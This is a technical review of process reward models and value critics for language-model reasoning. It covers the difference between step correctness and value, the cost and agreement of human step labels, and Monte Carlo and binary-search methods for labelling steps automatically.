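# Process Reward Models and Value Critics for Language-Model Reasoning: Data Cost, Generalisation and Alternatives

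## What process reward models and value critics predict

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's solution, usually for correctness. A value critic predicts how likely the language model is to reach the right answer from an unfinished solution. Developers use both, mostly in mathematics and programming, to get more detailed feedback on reasoning than a check of the final answer gives. Both have been expensive to train because they need a judgement or an estimate for every step instead of one for every solution.

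Process reward models and value critics both read a problem and some reasoning steps and return a number, typically between 0 and 1. But the number means something different for each, and that determines what data a developer has to collect and how long the data stay useful.

### How a language model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It draws each token at random from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, the language model is the policy. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, describe the policy as a map from the problem and the steps so far to a next step. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including its reasoning. Because sampling is random, one problem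 yields many different rollouts, some right and some wrong. A prefix is the problem together with the part of a solution written so far.

The text of a solution doesn't determine where one step ends and the next begins, so most researchers split it at line breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned their model to write one step per line to make the steps easy to separate.

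An answer checker is a program that compares the final answer with the known correct one. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so Uesato and colleagues needed only an exact text match. Code can be checked by running it against tests. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that such checks can grade large numbers of rollouts without a person reading any of them. But an answer checker can't detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) manually checked rollouts that had reached the right answer and found faulty reasoning in a substantial share of them, and more of it on harder problems.

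### One reward for thousands of tokens

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded rollouts more probable and unrewarded ones less so. If the answer checker is the only source of reward, each rollout earns a single 0 or 1 for its entire text. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts a typical rollout at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. The credit-assignment problem is to work out which steps in a long sequence caused the result.

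Suppose a rollout contains twelve sound steps, then a sign error, then a wrong answer. If the final reward is the only signal, training lowers the probability of all thirteen steps equally. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to show the problem with assigning one verdict evenly to every token. In principle, this error averages out over many samples, because sound openings appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. But *InT* (2026), a paper on credit assignment, argues that over hundreds of steps the noise can completely obscure the signal.

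An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right. This is useful when nobody knows the right answer, such as when a user brings a new problem. An ORM normally gives only one score per solution, so it doesn't help with credit assignment. PRMs and value critics score each step.

### Correctness looks back

Write x for the problem and y1, …, yT for the steps. A PRM that predicts correctness estimates

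P(step t is correct | x, y1, …, yt),

the probability that step t is correct given the problem and all the steps up to and including it. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define the term this way. Nothing that comes after step t enters the formula.

If step 4 is false, step 5 may still follow perfectly from it, and it is unclear whether to call step 5 correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the prefix, which is correct if it contains no logical error. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix is also incorrect. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake and counted everything from there on as wrong, while Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error. Under either convention, the PRM's task is essentially to locate the first error.

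Step scores can be multiplied because each is the probability that a step is correct, assuming the earlier steps are. If a PRM scores the steps of a three-step solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability that the whole solution is correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18.

"Correct" is a little looser in practice than the formula suggests. Lightman and colleagues told annotators to reject unreasonable steps as well as false ones, and allowed a neutral label for a step that was valid but a poor idea. Uesato and colleagues counted any step that the solver would have to undo before reaching the solution as a major mistake. Correctness labels thus depend on the annotators' instructions, but not on which model will write the next step.

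### Value looks ahead

The value of a prefix s under a policy π is

V(s; π) = E[R | π continues from s],

where R is the final reward and E stands for the average over all the ways the policy might continue. When R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no rewards along the way, this average is simply the probability of a right answer, as Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out. One can measure it. Let the policy finish the same prefix 100 times, and if 37 of the continuations reach the right answer, the value is about 0.37. The value after a step minus the value before it is the step's advantage: how much better or worse the step turned out than what the policy could expect at that point.

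A short arithmetic problem shows how much correctness and value can differ. A school buys 15 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 60 pencils, leaving 300. Two imaginary policies attempt the problem. The weak one can subtract but almost never multiplies two-digit numbers correctly, and it never rechecks its work. The strong one multiplies well and usually catches its own mistakes. The values below are invented for illustration.

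| Step | Free of error so far? | Value, weak policy | Value, strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The boxes hold 15 × 24 pencils. | yes | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2. 15 × 24 = 350. | no | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 3. Check: 10 × 24 = 240 and 5 × 24 = 120, which makes 360. | no | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 4. 360 − 60 = 300. | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Step 1 is correct, but the weak policy fails after it because the multiplication comes next. The strong policy recovers from step 2 seven times in ten, even though that step is wrong. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat both mismatches as labelling errors when value stands in for correctness. A correct step that precedes a failure is a false negative, and a wrong step that the policy later repairs is a false positive.

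Under the prefix rule, the label in the table stays "no" to the end even though step 3 repairs the mistake. Jia and colleagues limit their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction and treat backtracking separately. This restriction matters for models that routinely revise their own work.

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case similar to the pencils example. Two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, attempted a complex-number problem that asks for the shortest distance from a point to a curve. Both derived the same curve, a circle of radius 2 together with a straight line, by nearly identical steps. The larger model then identified the point as inside the circle and read off the distance, while the smaller one switched to a trigonometric substitution and failed to work it through. The paper puts the value of the shared prefix near 1 for the larger model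 and near 0 for the smaller. This is a single problem and not a measured success rate, but it is enough to refute the idea that value can be determined from the text alone.

### Why the names are muddled

The literature uses "PRM" for models that predict either target. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, called their model a PRM but defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is a value. *InT* uses "process reward model" as another name for a step-level value function, and Gadetsky and colleagues note both uses in a footnote. Here "PRM" means a model that scores steps, usually for correctness, and PRMs trained on value-like labels are identified as such.

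Uesato and colleagues trained their outcome reward model (ORM) by labelling every step of a rollout with the rollout's final verdict. Yu and colleagues showed that, under a squared-error loss, the best prediction for any prefix is then the average verdict over all the sampled rollouts that pass through it. That average estimates the prefix's value under the policy that produced the rollouts, so an ORM trained this way is a value critic whenever it scores an unfinished solution.

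Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM on final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed more closely with human labels of step correctness. They warn that this effect may be specific to their dataset. A possible explanation is that their policy seldom recovered from a mistake on these short problems, so a step's correctness and its value nearly coincided.

Researchers also disagree about which target to predict. The Qwen team's Zhang and colleagues hold that a PRM should give a fixed verdict on the current step, and that forecasts of future success only add noise. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in effect that the aim is to get more right answers, and that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. They favour advantage as the score because it credits a step for the progress it makes. Much of this disagreement is about purpose.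 A PRM used to find errors should not give 0.70 to the incorrect step "15 × 24 = 350", but giving full marks to a step that restates the question does little to raise a policy's success rate.

A very strong policy succeeds from almost any prefix and a very weak one fails from almost any, so values do not separate good steps from bad in either case. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a different policy from the one they are training.

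### What each target means for data

A correctness label stays valid when the model changes. Line 2 of the pencil solution is false whoever writes line 3, and it will still be false after the next round of training. The Qwen team could therefore train a PRM in 2025 on PRM800K, a set of human step labels that OpenAI had collected two years earlier on solutions from a GPT-4 model.

A trained PRM can become less accurate when the policy changes, even though its training labels remain true. It has learned to detect the kinds of mistake in its training solutions, and a new policy may make others. For example, a PRM trained mostly on arithmetic errors may give a high score to a proof that omits a case. A developer may therefore need to label fresh solutions from the new policy.

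Value labels go out of date when the policy changes. If the weak policy learns to multiply, the value of its first line might rise from 0.05 to 0.9 even though the line is the same. Value critics therefore need on-policy data, meaning rollouts sampled from the current version of the policy rather than from an older version or another model. *V0* stresses that a conventional critic has to keep training alongside the policy to track it.

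One comparison in that paper suggests that old results preserve much of the information about which problems are hard, but little about how the policy has changed. The comparison concerned estimates of a problem's value before any step had been taken. A baseline that relied on results from the previous pass through the training problems still ranked problems by difficulty fairly well for a given policy, scoring between 0.73 and 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But when it had to tell which of two versions of the policy had solved the same problem, it was right only 37 to 43 per cent of the time.

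Even a highly capable critic needs information about the policy it is evaluating. Shan and colleagues found that GPT-5, a far stronger model than the ones they were training, predicted values poorly without enough information about the policy. Their own critic takes the policy's size and recent average reward as input, along with the partial solution.

### Uses and types of scorer

In best-of-N, a developer samples N solutions and keeps the one the scoring model ranks highest. The developer can rank a solution by multiplying the correctness scores of its steps, but this doesn't work for values because each value already reflects the steps that follow. For PRMs with value-like labels, the Qwen team got better results by using only the last step's score.

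Guided search uses the scores while the policy is still generating the solution. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps for each of a few prefixes, and the search continues from only the extended prefixes with the best scores.

In reinforcement learning, a PRM can supply a reward at every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the step's probability of being correct as this reward, so that the rewards add up to the log-probability of an error-free solution. A value critic normally provides a baseline that algorithms such as PPO use to compute advantages, rather than a reward.

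For any of these uses, the scorer can be discriminative or generative. A discriminative scorer outputs a score in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as mapping the problem and the steps so far to a score between 0 and 1. A generative scorer writes an analysis of the partial solution before scoring it, which takes more computation per judgement.

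## Buying step labels from human annotators

The first process reward models learned from human labels on each step of model-written solutions. Uesato and colleagues collected about 10,000 labels at DeepMind in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 at OpenAI in 2023. Developers have since moved most labelling for training to automatic methods, but they still pay people to build test sets, and much of the procedure comes from these two studies.

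### What the annotators do

Lightman and colleagues used a single model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, to write solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. An annotator read each solution line by line and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative.

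Stopping annotation at the first error saves labour and makes for a fairer comparison with labels on whole solutions. Both kinds of label show whether a solution is correct, and step labels add only the location of the first error when it is wrong.

The annotators saw the right final answer but no worked solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards one method. Uesato and colleagues did supply a worked solution, as did Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) for *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 labelled solutions. The *ProcessBench* annotators had doctoral-level mathematics but still hesitated over olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve.

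OpenAI's first version of the task gave annotators several candidate next steps at each point and let them write their own if all were bad. The candidates were repetitive, and solutions often went through reasonable steps that made no progress. After about 40,000 labels, the team switched to labelling complete, pre-written solutions.

Both teams screened their annotators. OpenAI required 75% agreement with the researchers on 30 test questions, then mixed further checks into the work. DeepMind admitted 21 of 91 candidates and later discarded the work of four of the 21, about a fifth of its training data. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions but used only about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training, after removing labels from quality checks and steps that annotators couldn't finish. A developer can therefore expect to buy perhaps a third more labels than it will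 use.

Counting neutral steps as correct rather than wrong raised the PRM's final score only slightly, from 77.4% to 78.2%. VisualProcessBench, a newer test set of problems with images, still uses all three labels for its 26,950 steps, but *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) leaves neutral steps out of the overall score.

### Do step labels beat answer checks?

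On grade-school mathematics, using human step labels instead of automatic grading made little difference to final-answer accuracy. Uesato and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 GSM8K problems. They trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on automatically graded solutions, 96 per problem. When each model helped choose among 96 candidate solutions, the final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. In reinforcement learning, the error rates were 12.9% with the PRM and 12.7% with the ORM.

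Human annotators also looked for faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and found it in 3.5% of the solutions chosen with the PRM and 4.4% of those chosen with the ORM. These figures are too uncertain to show which method is better, because each is based on 200 problems and changes by several points depending on whether one rater or both had to see a mistake. The gap was larger between policies that used no reward model. One trained only on final answers had faulty reasoning behind 19.8% of its correct answers, compared with 11.4% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their final-answer error rates were nearly equal, at 23.5% and 22.3%.

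Uesato and colleagues initialised the PRM from the trained ORM because the human dataset was small. Their comparison therefore measures what 10,000 human labels add to a model that has already learned from hundreds of thousands of automatic grades.

Lightman and colleagues found that step labels clearly worked better than outcome labels. Their step-label dataset, PRM800K, covers 12,000 problems. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems and kept the one their PRM ranked highest. That solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. Their ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. The PRM's lead over both grew with the number of samples.

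They also tested the models on new questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take for college credit, and from the AMC school mathematics competitions. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
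| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam, though it beat majority voting in physics by only two questions. The ORM beat majority voting overall only because of the AMC questions. Majority voting did better than the ORM on all three AP exams.

OpenAI's study used a stronger base model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind's. Lightman and colleagues think the number of labels explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. To test this, they trained much smaller reward models on labels from their large PRM instead of human annotators. At each dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, the small models trained on the same solutions and differed only in the type of label. Those trained on step labels did better at every size. A small set of step labels worked about as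 well as a large set of outcome labels, which fits the DeepMind result.

This experiment shows that step labels can help models far smaller than GPT-4. It also rules out the explanation that OpenAI's PRM simply had better solutions to learn from. But it doesn't separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of problem difficulty, because it didn't test grade-school questions again.

### Choosing which solutions to label

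Most randomly chosen solutions are a poor use of an annotator's time, because the PRM already scores them correctly. Active learning uses the current model to pick the examples that are most worth labelling. For the bulk of PRM800K, OpenAI did this in ten rounds:

1. Sample many solutions to each problem.
2. Check the final answers automatically and keep the wrong ones.
3. Rank these by the score from the current best PRM.
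4. Send the highest-ranked ones to annotators, who label each up to its first error.
5. Retrain the PRM on all the labels so far and begin again.

Lightman and colleagues call the chosen examples "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. The PRM scores them highly, but their final answers are wrong, so each must contain at least one wrong step. The human labels show which steps the PRM misjudged. Only 13.2% of the solutions in these rounds ended in a right answer, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because most solutions begin with correct steps before they go wrong.

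Repeating the whole human project without active learning would have cost too much, so the team estimated the benefit by simulation. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. They filled 80% of the training set with the most convincing wrong-answer solutions and 20% with the most convincing of the rest. The large PRM then labelled the steps, marking a step as wrong if it gave the negative label a probability above 20%. The team compared how fast performance rose with the amount of data and estimated that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The model trained on the largest set, with 200 solutions per problem, performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because selecting a fifth of the pool left less variety.

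The 2.6 figure is based on the number of labels, not the hours spent labelling. A person probably needs longer to find a convincing error than an obvious one, while the simulated labeller takes the same time for both. The simulated labeller may also miss some errors that the small PRM missed but a careful human might catch.

Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the selecting model during the simulation, as they had between rounds of human labelling. Training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. So the simulation supports choosing convincing wrong answers to label, but gives no evidence that the repeated retraining in step 5 helped.

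*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also selects which solutions to label, but uses a model instead of human annotators. It gave a PRM many output heads that each score the same step. A solution was kept for labelling if, on any step up to the first predicted error, the heads disagreed or their average score showed low confidence. A judge model (a general language model prompted to check each step) then supplied the labels. With a pool of 100,000 solutions, this matched training on the full pool while using half the labels. Unlike OpenAI's method, this selection method doesn't require a known final answer.

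### What the labels cost

Assuming 30 seconds per label and $30 an hour, PRM800K's 800,000 labels would take roughly 6,700 hours, or a little over three years of full-time work for one person, and cost about $200,000. The full 1.09 million labels would take about 9,000 hours at the same speed. At two minutes per label, the 800,000 labels would take nearly 27,000 hours.

Harder mathematics can take far longer than that. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for proofs. Grading and reviewing the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. At this rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would need about 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person.

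Part of the reason is that a proof has no short answer to check against. The annotators had to verify that each theorem applied and that the proof covered every case. They also labelled every step instead of stopping at the first error. Few people can do this work. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

*MathDebugger* (2025) reports a cost of about $50,000 for two months of work by 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers. This covered checking synthetic mathematics questions as well as locating the earliest error in wrong answers, so it is not the cost of step labels alone.

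Longer solutions also cost more to label. Yu and colleagues point out that the cost of step labels grows with the number of problems, multiplied by the number of solutions per problem and the number of steps per solution. With an answer checker, outcome labels need only one reference answer per problem, regardless of the number or length of the solutions.

Modern reasoning traces make this difference very large. A 30,000-token trace is perhaps 22,000 words, which takes about an hour and a half just to read. An annotator judging step 200 also has to remember what the previous 199 steps established. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a test set of long records of AI agents at work, annotators typically needed 30 to 40 minutes to find the one step that caused a failure. At that rate, its 1,343 annotations would have taken roughly 670 to 900 hours.

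One way to control the cost is to pay for human work once per problem instead of once per solution. In *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search images, one person recorded a reference line of reasoning for each of 1,104 questions. This took about 1.5 minutes per question, or 27.6 hours in total. A judge model then compared every new rollout with the reference, so further training needed no more annotation. The method works only if a good solution resembles the reference closely enough for the judge to recognise it.

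### Annotators disagree most on the hardest cases

Researchers often report agreement between annotators as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When Uesato and colleagues' annotators looked for the first error in training solutions, they agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. When they judged whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound, they agreed 87% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.34. Most of those solutions were sound, so two people who approved nearly everything would have agreed often.

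An answer checker already catches wrong answers, so human judgement adds most when the answer is right but the reasoning is faulty. Those mistakes are subtler, and annotators agree on them least, which is a problem for anyone buying labels.

Annotators also agree less often on harder problems. ProcessBench required three matching verdicts from at most five experts and discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement. Among the flawed solutions that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on 66.7% of those to grade-school problems but only 47.8% of those from the hardest olympiad-level set. The true rates of agreement among the first three experts must be lower, because these percentages leave out the discarded solutions.

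Experts can also agree that a solution contains an error but disagree about where it is. In a pilot reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators graded 18 solutions to very hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on the final answer and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64%. The annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploration, when a model tries an idea and then drops it. Reasoning models do this often, so instructions for labelling their solutions need an explicit rule for it.

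For agents, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for the critical error on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, but 0.674 on longer records with more code. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for coding agents, depending on the label. Labelling its more than 63,000 steps by hand would have cost too much, so a language model drafted the annotations and two people checked each one. Some of their agreement may come from starting with the same draft.

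### Where human labels go now

The 2026 survey by Zheng and colleagues describes human step labels as seed examples and a standard for checking cheaper methods. But a PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels, beat the open PRMs available in late 2024 on ProcessBench.

New training sets often involve no human annotators. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) used a judge model to label 31,728 rollouts from an agent that answers questions by searching documents. It checked 500 samples against a stronger language model instead of a person and got a kappa of 0.61. It also dropped the rule of stopping at the first error, because an agent can recover from a bad search by trying another one.

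## Labelling steps by sampling many continuations

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the human annotator with a language model. To label a step, a developer has the model continue from that step several times and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. This takes no human judgement beyond an answer key, so developers can produce millions of labels. But the labels are noisy, and producing them takes a lot of compute when solutions are long. They also measure a step's value, meaning the model's chance of reaching the right answer from it, rather than whether the step is correct.

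### The procedure

Most later work follows *Math-Shepherd*, which labels a solution like this:

1. Take a problem with a known answer, sample a solution and split it into steps.
2. Cut the solution after step t, keeping the problem and everything up to the cut.
3. Have a language model, known as the completer, write K separate continuations from the cut to a final answer.
4. Compare each final answer with the known one.
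5. Turn the number of successes into a label for step t, then move on to the next step.

A step's soft label is the fraction of its sampled continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 if none does. If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

The argument for the hard label is that one successful continuation shows the right answer can still be reached. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* that, flukes aside, the prefix should then count as correct in logical reasoning.

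Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team used this recipe on a large scale in January 2025. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each from models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They split the solutions at blank lines and sampled eight continuations from every step, using a completer of the same size as the model that wrote the solution. They dropped all steps after the first one with no successful continuations. They built the PRM from one of their mathematics models by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score at the end of each step.

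### What the sampling costs

Labelling 10,000 solutions of ten steps each, with eight continuations per step, takes 10,000 × 10 × 8 = 800,000 continuations. That is 400 million tokens if each continuation is 500 tokens long, and 12 billion if each is 15,000, a realistic length for a model that reasons at length. If the Qwen team's 3 to 4 million solutions also averaged ten steps, labelling them took 240 to 320 million continuations.

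Even 12 billion tokens is a low estimate for long reasoning, because it assumes only ten cuts per solution. Each step in a 30,000-token solution would then be 3,000 tokens long, so its label would give little idea of where the mistake is. Shorter steps require more cuts. If step length is fixed, a longer solution needs both more cuts and more text after each cut, so the number of generated tokens grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. The table compares two invented solutions, assuming that continuations are as long as the text they replace.

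| | Short solution | Long solution |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 200 |
| Tokens per step | 50 | 150 |
| Tokens in the solution | 500 | 30,000 |
| Continuations, at eight per step | 80 | 1,600 |
| Tokens in all continuations | 18,000 | 23.9 million |

The long solution has 60 times as many tokens, but labelling it takes about 1,300 times as many tokens. Labelling 10,000 such solutions would take about 240 billion. An easy way to reduce this is to label the steps in order and stop at the first one with no successful continuations, as Ding, Shi and colleagues did in *SCAN* (2025). This helps most with solutions that go wrong early.

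### Noise from small samples

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the true rate is p, the standard error of a soft label from K continuations (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1 − p)/K). For p = 0.5 and K = 8, this is about 0.18, so a label of 0.25 or 0.75 would be unsurprising. Halving the error to 0.09 takes four times as many continuations.

A step gets a positive hard label if at least one of its K sampled continuations reaches the correct answer. If each continuation independently does so with probability p, the chance of a positive label is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which depends on the number of continuations as well as on the step.

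| True success rate | Positive hard label, 8 continuations | Positive hard label, 32 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% |

A PRM trained on hard labels learns to predict whether at least one of K continuations from a step will reach the right answer. Raising K makes the labels more lenient, because the completer gets more chances to recover from a bad step. In *Math-Shepherd*, hard labels from four continuations matched human labels on 86% of 160 steps, and agreement fell as the number of continuations rose.

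A small chance of mislabelling each step adds up over a whole solution. Suppose all ten steps of a solution are correct and the completer succeeds from each of them 30% of the time. With eight attempts per step, each step has a 5.8% chance of getting no successes and therefore a hard label of 0. The chance that at least one of the ten steps is mislabelled this way is about 45%.

Noise in soft labels should average out in training, because each label is right on average and the PRM trains on many similar steps. But *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a PRM may fit the random error in each success rate, and proposes training on the counts of successes and attempts instead. The rate doesn't show how many attempts it is based on, since 1 success in 2 attempts and 16 in 32 both give 0.5. If every step has the same number of attempts, though, a simple binomial model leads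 to the same best prediction as ordinary cross-entropy training on the rate, so counts help only if the PRM also predicts how reliable its own score is.

### Errors that more sampling leaves in place

Sampling more continuations gives a better estimate of a step's value, but it doesn't make that value a better measure of whether the step is correct. In the pencils problem from the first section, with the weak policy as the completer, there is about a 66% chance that all eight continuations from the correct first step would fail, giving that step a hard label of 0. The strong policy often recovers from the wrong second step, so with it as the completer, that step would almost certainly get a hard label of 1.

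*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of such a recovery. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133, and the solution so far has wrongly factored 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from this error and gets a fraction, while a strong completer notices that these factors can't give whole numbers, factors 133 again as 19 × 7, and reaches the right answer, 205.

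Ding and colleagues used the human labels in ProcessBench to measure how often completers misplace the first error, with eight continuations per step. Llama-3.1-8B got the location wrong in 56.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 51.8%, including cases where the completer missed an error or marked one in a correct solution. Sampling noise and the difference between a step's value and its correctness both contribute to these figures.

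Completers marked errors too early mainly on problems they seldom solved. The stronger Qwen model marked errors too late mainly on problems it usually solved, because it could correct the mistake until further mistakes accumulated. On these problems, its labels were usually close to the true location.

The Qwen team's PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels found errors less accurately than one trained on far fewer human-labelled solutions. The team attributes this to the labels' dependence on the completer.

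A step's position also affects its label. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists less accurate labels for early steps among the method's weaknesses. Suppose a completer gets each remaining step right 90% of the time and never repairs a mistake. In a flawless ten-step solution, its success rate is 0.39 after step 1 and 0.9 after step 9, only because more steps remain after step 1. If the completer is 99% accurate per step on a 200-step solution, its success rate after step 1 is 0.14, and all eight sampled continuations would fail 31% of the time.

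Wrong reference answers also corrupt the step labels, because even a completer that reasons perfectly then gets no successes. Ding and colleagues found that adding some synthetic problem sets made their PRM significantly worse. They suspect that many of the problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

### Hard or soft labels?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether soft or hard labels work better. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

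*MM-PRM* (2025) compared soft and hard labels on school mathematics problems with images, using each PRM to choose among 16 solutions. When a solution's score was the average of its step scores, the soft-label PRM chose a right answer 43.0% of the time and the hard-label PRM 34.4%. The policy alone was right 33.9% of the time, so the hard-label PRM was barely better than choosing at random. Soft labels did better under all six ways of combining the step scores, but by only 0.6 percentage points when a solution's score was its lowest step score.

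The Qwen team found little difference between hard and soft labels when training on 3 million unfiltered examples. Hard labels did much better once the team kept only the 1.5 million examples on which a judge model agreed with the sampling-based labels about the location of the error. The team also varied the fraction of continuations that must succeed for a step to be labelled positive, from 1/8 to 7/8, and results got worse as this threshold rose. It recommends counting a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

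Filtering probably explains much of the disagreement. After filtering, a hard label of 0 usually marks a real error, while a soft label of 0.4 on a correct step mostly reflects how difficult the rest of the problem was for the completer. Without filtering, a step with one success in eight gets the same hard label as a step with eight in eight, which discards useful evidence that the first step may be wrong. Soft labels did better than hard labels, or about as well, in all three comparisons on unfiltered data, so they are the safer choice there.

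### Searching for the first error

A PRM needs labels only up to the first error, so there is no need to sample at every step. OmegaPRM, the method developed by Luo and colleagues, finds the error in a wrong-answer solution by binary search:

1. Cut the solution in the middle and sample k continuations.
2. If any succeeds, treat the first half as correct and search the second half. If none succeeds, search the first half.
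3. Repeat until the remaining piece is a single step.

In the paper's example, some continuations from steps 4 and 6 succeed but none from step 7 do, so three checks locate the error at step 7. With k continuations per check, a solution of M steps needs about k × log₂M continuations instead of k × M. OmegaPRM divides solutions into about 16 pieces and uses eight continuations per check, so it needs about 32 continuations instead of 128.

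The search relies on every check being correct. If all eight continuations from a correct midpoint fail, the search continues in the first half, which has no errors, and can't return to the second. If the completer repairs an error in the first half, the search moves to the second half and misses the error. To reduce both problems, the team left out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model.

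OmegaPRM also keeps every continuation it samples. Each one is part of a complete solution, so those with wrong answers can go through the same search, and the results form a tree of solutions with shared openings. To choose the next one, the algorithm gives each candidate a score of

0.5^(1 − success rate) × 0.9^(length/500),

where the success rate is that of the prefix and the length is in tokens. It adds a bonus for prefixes that it has rarely searched. A 500-token continuation scores 0.83 if it starts from a prefix with a success rate of 0.875, and 0.49 if the rate is 0.125. The formula favours short failures from promising positions, an idea adapted from OpenAI's "convincing wrong-answer" solutions.

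Luo and colleagues report that the same amount of computation produced 15 million labels with OmegaPRM and 200,000 with sampling at every step, a 75-fold gain. A gain that large is hard to derive from the algorithm. Making four checks instead of 16 reduces the work by a factor of four. Reusing continuations avoids sampling new solutions, but that saves only one rollout in 129 when every step of a 16-step solution gets eight continuations. A developer would be safer planning for a fourfold gain. Labels from one tree also overlap because their solutions share opening steps, and the team trained on only a random tenth of the labels.

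*MM-PRM* used the same method to get about 747,000 labels from 10,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 continuations per problem. If most problems reached the limit, it used about 13 continuations per label, more than the Qwen team's eight.

The benefit to accuracy was also modest. On a 500-problem MATH test, Google's Gemini Pro model solved 51% of problems with one attempt and 67.2% with an unweighted vote among 64 attempts. Weighting the vote by OmegaPRM's scores raised this to 69.4%. Scores from a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and scores from one trained on Gemini solutions labelled at every step gave no improvement over the unweighted vote.

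Ding and colleagues decided against tree search because each check depends on the result of the previous one, which makes it hard to run checks in parallel. They report that sampling at each step gave comparable results and was much more efficient in practice.

*SAPO* (2026) reduces sampling further by using a trained verifier to predict where the first error is. The policy then samples continuations around that point to check the prediction, and the verifier is retrained on the corrected labels. However, sampling may never reach an error that the verifier scores highly.

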